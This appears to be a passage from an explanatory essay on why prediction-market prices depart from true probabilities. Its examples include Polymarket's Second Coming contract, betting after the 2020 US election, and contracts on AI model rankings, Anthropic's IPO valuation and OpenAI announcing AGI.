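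Neyman rejected the idea that people were buying Yes as a joke, because several had spent hundreds of dollars. Commenters replied that people spend far more than that on jokes. Neyman also dismissed the idea that buyers sincerely expected Yes to win. One buyer of the next year's contract had lost $58,000 on Yes by November 2026, according to Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus’ return* (2026). The buyer's motive can't be inferred from the loss, because a bet on other traders' need for cash would have lost money in the same way.

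The last possibility is that Polymarket might pay out on Yes by mistake. Holders of a separate digital token vote on disputed results, and a commenter noted that a contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal resolved Yes although there had been no deal. Neyman thought that Polymarket, to protect its reputation, would overrule a vote that wrongly declared the Second Coming. But p in the formula is the chance that the contract pays, rightly or wrongly, so a 1% risk of a wrong payout would have raised the ceiling from 2.9 cents to 3.9. At a price of 3 cents, traders who wanted a Treasury bill's return must have put that risk at no more than a small fraction of 1%.

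Polymarket's market on whether Jesus would return in 2025 paid out to those who bet No. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* gives a price of 97.1 cents for No at around the time of Neyman's post, an annualised return of just under 4%. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts total betting for the year at $3.3 million. The 5.5% gain in its title went to people who bought No in April, when it was cheapest.

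Polymarket opened another contract for 2026, and Yes started the year between 2 and 3 cents. Early in February, Polymarket added a second market on whether Yes in the first would be trading above 5 cents between midnight and 1 a.m. on 17 February. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people then began buying Yes in the original market to win their bets in the new one. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the price peaked at 4.7 cents on 10 February and that the second market resolved No after more than $665,000 of trading. Polymarket advertised the rise on social media. Sethi wrote in the newsletter *Imperfect Information* that most traders knew the chance was "precisely zero" and were trying to outguess one another.

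Sceptics had little reason to stop them, because even at the peak, buying No and holding it to the end of the year paid only about 5.6% a year. Such a contract is cheap to manipulate, since its price can double before buying No pays much more than a Treasury bill.

By 12 June the price was back to 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026). Buying No then returned about 3.9% a year, again close to the Treasury rate. Traders had exchanged nearly $64 million of the contract by then, but only $1.83 million was still outstanding. Most buyers were apparently trading in and out, which fits betting on the price and pursuing rewards better than it fits believing that Jesus would return. Neyman had joked that Jesus would probably return in an election year, when traders want cash most. 2026 is a midterm election year, but Parry reports that Yes spent most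 of the year between 1 and 4 cents, not clearly higher than in 2025.

### An election already decided

After the 2020 US presidential election, prices were much further from 0 and 100 than the wait for payment could explain. News organisations declared Joe Biden the winner within days, but weeks later contracts on his victory still sold for 85 cents on PredictIt. After fees, a buyer would have received 93.6 cents per contract, a gain of 10% in about two months, but the $850 stake limit capped the profit at about $86. Scott Alexander's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (2024) says that PredictIt's prices implied a 9% chance for Trump long after the result was known, and that some of the bets would pay out only if Trump won California.

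Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, had neither PredictIt's fees nor its cap. Its contract on Trump's defeat stayed around 85 cents for more than a month and briefly fell to 82. On 11 December the Supreme Court rejected the attempt to overturn the vote, and the price rose only to 88.

Vitalik Buterin, who helped create Ethereum, took the other side of these bets and described the experience in an essay on HackerNoon. He had put $2,000 on Trump's defeat before the election, and afterwards increased the position to $308,249. He made a profit of $56,803, a return equivalent to about 175% a year.

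Buterin had to lock up collateral as well as the stake. Augur's contracts traded in DAI, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, but Buterin's wealth was in ether, Ethereum's currency. Selling ether would have meant missing any rise in its price, so Buterin borrowed DAI against it, pledging more than $3 of ether for every dollar borrowed. The bet therefore locked up about $1 million, while Trump's supporters needed only about $60,000 to take the other side. Allowing for a 3% chance that Augur would fail or pay the wrong side, Buterin put the return at about 35% a year. That is attractive, but less so to people used to cryptocurrencies that can multiply in value.

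Buterin also had to trade through another site because Augur's own didn't work properly for him. There, orders above $5,000 to $10,000 moved the price too far to be worthwhile.

Buterin thought fear of a software failure or a rigged result was less important. Augur also sold a contract that paid if the question was declared invalid, and its price stayed below 2 cents. Anyone planning an attack could have made 50 times their money with it, so traders who feared one should have been buying it. Buterin thought many capable people had assumed there must be a good reason nobody was taking the money.

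With two months to go and a required annual return of 5%, the formula allows an impossible event to be priced at 0.8 cents. Traders would have had to demand about 165% a year for waiting alone to explain a price of 15 cents. Augur's prices before the election had also matched PredictIt's, which Buterin took as evidence against blaming fees and limits. But few people who followed politics closely knew how to trade on a blockchain, and Augur had barriers of its own, which weakens the comparison.

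Some bettors also believed that Trump could still win, since he was contesting the result in court and had appointed three of the Supreme Court's justices. Buterin at first thought 15% was a reasonable guess at his chances. Odds on Betfair, which had low fees and high limits, reportedly still implied about a 10% chance. When people on one forum recommended PredictIt's contracts as free money, others replied that the price reflected bettors' belief in a Trump win more than any fault in the site.

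On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Biden's victory. The next day, one forum member who had agreed that the contracts were free money wrote that they were no longer so sure. Another suggested that some of the people still betting on Trump might have been among those looking for ways to disrupt the handover, and so might have judged the danger better than the sceptics did. The attempt failed and the contracts paid out, but sceptics who had put the risk at zero in December had probably underestimated it.

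Traders' beliefs and the wait for payment can together explain the price. If traders gave Trump a 10% chance and wanted a return of 35% a year, Buterin's figure, the formula puts Yes at about 14 cents. A 2% chance and a required return of 125% a year would give the same price.

Betting on settled elections has continued on a larger scale. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) reports Wired's count.

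## Reading market prices on AI questions

Traders can bet on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of the month. They can also bet on whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a person, before 2030. The first bet ties up money for weeks and the second for years, so the same price can fit very different probabilities. To work out which probabilities a price fits:

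1. Read the resolution rule and the date. Check what counts as Yes, who decides, and whether the contract could settle early or late.
2. Find the highest price anyone is offering for Yes (the bid), the lowest price at which anyone is selling it (the ask), and how much money is available at each. Note the fees and any interest.
3. Calculate the yearly return on No. If No costs n dollars including fees and the wait is T years, a winning No contract returns (1/n)^(1/T) − 1 a year.
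4. Compare that return with a safe rate, such as the 4% or so on a Treasury bill.
5. Choose a required return r and work out the range of probabilities. If Yes costs a dollars including fees, nobody expects to profit from either side when the probability lies between 1 − n(1 + r)^T and a(1 + r)^T. If the exchange pays interest at a rate i, divide (1 + r) by (1 + i) first.
6. Compare the range with forecasts that tie up no money, such as those on Metaculus, where people compete for accuracy scores. Make sure that the question and the deadline are the same.

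If the lower figure in step 5 is negative, the price fits an event that can't happen.

### Eighteen days and thirteen months

On 13 October 2026, with 18 days left to run, Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model of October priced Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%. Meta had been at about 1.5% before it released its Muse Wonder models, according to a Taiwanese news report, 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026).

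A No share on Meta cost about 96.5 cents, or 96.6 with Polymarket's fee on technology contracts. A win would have returned 3.5% in 18 days, which compounds to about 100% a year. If traders required a return of 5% a year, the price was consistent with a probability between 3.1% and 3.6%. A 1-cent gap between bid and ask would widen that range to 2.7–4.2%. At the same required return, fees and waiting could have kept the price of an impossible outcome no higher than about a quarter of a cent, so they explain very little of Meta's price. The rise from 1.5 cents presumably reflects what buyers thought of the new models.

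These contracts define "best" narrowly. In the one that settles at the end of 2026, it means first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI. If the leaderboard is offline, the market stays open and everyone's money stays locked up until it returns.

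The year-end contract was harder to interpret in the summer. On about 29 July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was priced at 3 cents in Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. At that price, a No share would return about 7% a year if xAI did not have the best model. That return is consistent with any probability from 0.9% to 3.2% that xAI would have it.

A contract on Anthropic's stock market listing could take even longer to settle. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had an end date of 31 December 2027. Yes on a valuation between $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion cost 7.8 cents and No cost 94.9, so the bid for Yes was 5.1 cents. If the money stays locked up for the full 13 months or so, a winning No share returns just under 5% a year, and the prices are consistent with a probability anywhere from zero to 8.5%. But the contract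 should settle once Anthropic's shares start trading. If that took only two months, the return would be about 35% a year and the probability range would narrow to 4.1–8.2%.

Some traders may have expected a short wait. Someone was selling Yes on a valuation of $2.5 trillion or more for 0.3 cents, which amounts to offering 99.7 cents for No. When money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, that offer makes sense only if No pays out within about three weeks. Or the seller may have already owned Yes and wanted to get rid of it.

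The headline percentages don't show the bids and asks, and some are not prices at which anyone had agreed to trade. Polymarket's page lists a valuation of $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion at 7%, which is the midpoint between a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1 cents. Orrery's page also lists "Company B", apparently a placeholder for a firm to be named later, at 50 cents with no trading.

The table shows how much the wait matters when Yes costs 5 cents and No costs 95. It uses Polymarket's technology fee, a required return of 5% and no interest.

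| Time to resolution | Yearly return on No | Probabilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 172% | 4.6–5.2% |
| 5 months | 13% | 2.9–5.3% |
| 13 months | 4.7% | 0–5.5% |
| 3 years | 1.7% | 0–6.0% |

With 18 days left, a price of 5 cents is a fairly precise estimate, at least of what traders believe, but with 13 months left, readers can't tell from that price whether the chance is 5% or zero.

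The probability a price implies also depends on whether the exchange pays interest. Polymarket was paying interest on some events in March, but none of them concerned AI. On Kalshi, which pays 3.5% interest, a 5-cent price with 13 months to run is consistent with a probability of 3.2–5.4%.

### Comparing with other forecasts

Outside forecasts sometimes differ from market prices by far more than costs can explain. On 27 August 2026, Kalshi traders were offering nearly 60 cents for a contract on Anthropic leading LiveBench's coding leaderboard on 31 December. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

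With four months to go, a 60-cent price fits probabilities of about 58–63%, even if stakes earn no interest. Anyone who agreed with the panel could have bought No for about 40 cents and expected to get back 65 cents, so the panel and the traders evidently disagreed about the models. Anthropic led at the time with 85.99 points to OpenAI's 83.94, but seven of the eight panellists thought a new OpenAI model under its Codex coding brand might change the standings.

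Under the rules, all nine listed contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins, such as Abacus.AI, which was then fifth on the leaderboard. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If traders agreed, the nine Yes prices should add up to about 90 cents, and scaling them up to 100 would overstate every listed company's chance.

Forecasts about AGI can seem comparable when they are about different events. In an article apparently from late 2025, The Information reported that traders on the real-money sites Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Traders on the play-money site Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Both forecasts could be right, because the first is about one company announcing AGI within a year and the second is about anyone building it within roughly a decade.

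Locked-up money doesn't explain the prices of 11% to 15% either, since a year's wait at 5% interest accounts for less than 5 cents. Sceptics who bought No at 85 to 89 cents stood to make 12% to 18% if they were right.

### Which way cheap prices err

Even when costs are small, buyers of cheap contracts tend to lose money, so low prices probably overstate an event's chances more often than they understate them. The size of the error depends heavily on the market and on how researchers average the results.

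*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Before fees, buyers who held to resolution would have lost 19% of the money they spent on contracts below 10 cents and gained 0.8% on contracts at 90 cents or more. The 19% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When every contract counts equally, the loss is 6%. When the researchers combined contracts on the same event, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally, buyers gained 4%.

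Buyers of technology contracts priced below 10 cents lost 21% when each contract counted equally and 19% per dollar spent, though the interval for the second figure again includes zero. If a 20% loss applied evenly across these prices, a 5-cent technology contract would be worth about 4 cents, still well above zero.

In the same study, longshot buyers lost 21% per dollar even in markets with no reported fee. Sceptics need to lock up less money on events where Polymarket lets them convert No contracts into Yes contracts on the rival outcomes. If locked-up money were the main cause of the losses, longshot buyers should have lost less on those events, but they lost 26% per dollar, against 10% on other events. However, the two groups contained different events, and the data don't show how much money each trader tied up. The comparison counts against a simple explanation based on costs, but it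 doesn't establish that a taste for longshots caused the losses.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how far prices bunch toward 50 cents. Le fitted a slope for each subject and time to resolution. A slope of 1 generally means prices match outcomes, and a higher slope means cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close.

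A 10-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 5% at a slope of 1.32, and about 2% at the slope of 1.73 for political contracts more than a month from resolution. For entertainment contracts the slope was 0.96, so the chance stays close to 10%. These conversions are rough because they ignore the other term in Le's fit, which shifts all the probabilities up or down.

Readers can't look up the right slope for AI questions because Le has no technology category and leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Kalshi's fees averaged between 1.2 and 1.3 cents per contract in both politics and sports, so they don't explain why political prices were so much less accurate than sports prices. The remaining causes include locked-up money, strong disagreement among traders and a preference for longshots, but the data can't separate their effects.

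*Makers and Takers*, by Bürgi and colleagues, reports losses on cheap Kalshi contracts that remain after allowing for fees, so fees can't be the whole cause. Locked-up money and a preference for longshots could each explain the rest, but comparing prices with payouts can't distinguish between them.

A sceptic can also win nearly every bet without having found a wrong price. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, simulated 11,924 purchases of No on temperature contracts priced below 10 cents in July 2026, one to two days before the day's peak. The bets won 97.8% of the time but overall lost 0.13% before fees and 0.23% after them. Yes won about 260 times, roughly as often as the prices implied, so rounding those prices down to zero would have been a mistake.

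### What an AGI contract pays for

Questions about AGI take a long time to resolve, and the definition of AGI is disputed. Kalshi's contract avoids the dispute by paying if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. OpenAI could announce AGI while most researchers disagree, or build it and call it something else. The price is therefore partly a forecast of how OpenAI will describe its products.

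Solflare's undated page lists a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. With three years left, a 44-cent price is consistent with probabilities from 33% to 53% if the trader earns no interest, and from 40% to 48% at Kalshi's current rate. The wait for a payout therefore makes it harder to infer a probability from a mid-range price too, but 44 cents is still inconsistent with a chance near zero.

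Polymarket's version, which covers an announcement by the end of 2026, also allows a consensus of credible reporting to settle the question. Few people have traded it. Polymarket Explorer's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* lists 504 traders, $78,000 of total volume and $9,139 of liquidity (money in orders waiting to be filled), so a few hundred dollars could probably move the price noticeably. By comparison, a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June drew $1.82 million.

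Winning bets on the most extreme AI outcomes may also be worth little. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this problem by asking how anyone would collect on a bet that nuclear war would break out. Someone who bets on human extinction can't spend the winnings. An AI that transformed the economy might leave the exchange unable to pay, or make an extra dollar much less useful. Buyers would then offer less for Yes than its true probability would justify.

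Let v be the value of a dollar to traders if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't, counting the risk that the exchange never pays. If the true probability is p, and leaving out fees and waiting, Yes breaks even at

pv / (pv + 1 − p).

When v is 1, the price equals the probability p. When v is a quarter, a 5-cent price implies a probability of 17%. When v is zero, a Yes share is worthless however likely the event is, and a sceptic can sell it at any price without risking a loss that matters.

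The same effect can push a price up. In July 2018, Mowshowitz looked at a contract on whether the digital currency ether, then at $480, would end the year above $500. The contract traded at 74%. It paid out in ether, so a winning Yes share would be worth more than a winning No share. Mowshowitz thought ether might be worth three times as much if it ended the year above $500 as if it ended below. With v at 3 and an even chance of Yes, the formula gives a price of 75 cents.

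Some people would also value a dollar more after bad news about AI. An investor with a large holding in AI companies might buy Yes on a crash as insurance and knowingly overpay. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presented this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". With under three months left, the true chance would be roughly 4.7% to 6.3% if we allow only for costs, but demand for insurance could mean it is lower. The article also doesn't define a burst, and AI shares could fall a long way without meeting the contract's definition.

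For most AI contracts, v is probably close to 1. Polymarket would still pay out after a change of leader on Chatbot Arena or an announcement by OpenAI. The problem grows with more drastic events, so prices are least useful for the AI risks that worry people most.

### Low prices and fast progress

A low price on an AI contract does not show that the event is impossible, even though fees and the wait for payout can hold the price of an impossible event above zero. A probability range of 0–5.5% includes 5% as well as zero, and these costs give no reason to prefer the lower end.

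The record of AI forecasts is a reason to treat market prices on AI questions with caution. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 2030 among AI experts. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

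These results concern forecasts, not contract prices, so they don't show that Yes contracts on fast progress were too cheap. But they do weaken the last step of the procedure, because people who forecast without tying up money can still underestimate progress, even though they avoid the costs that distort a market price. A low market price that matches a low forecast may be wrong for the same reason.
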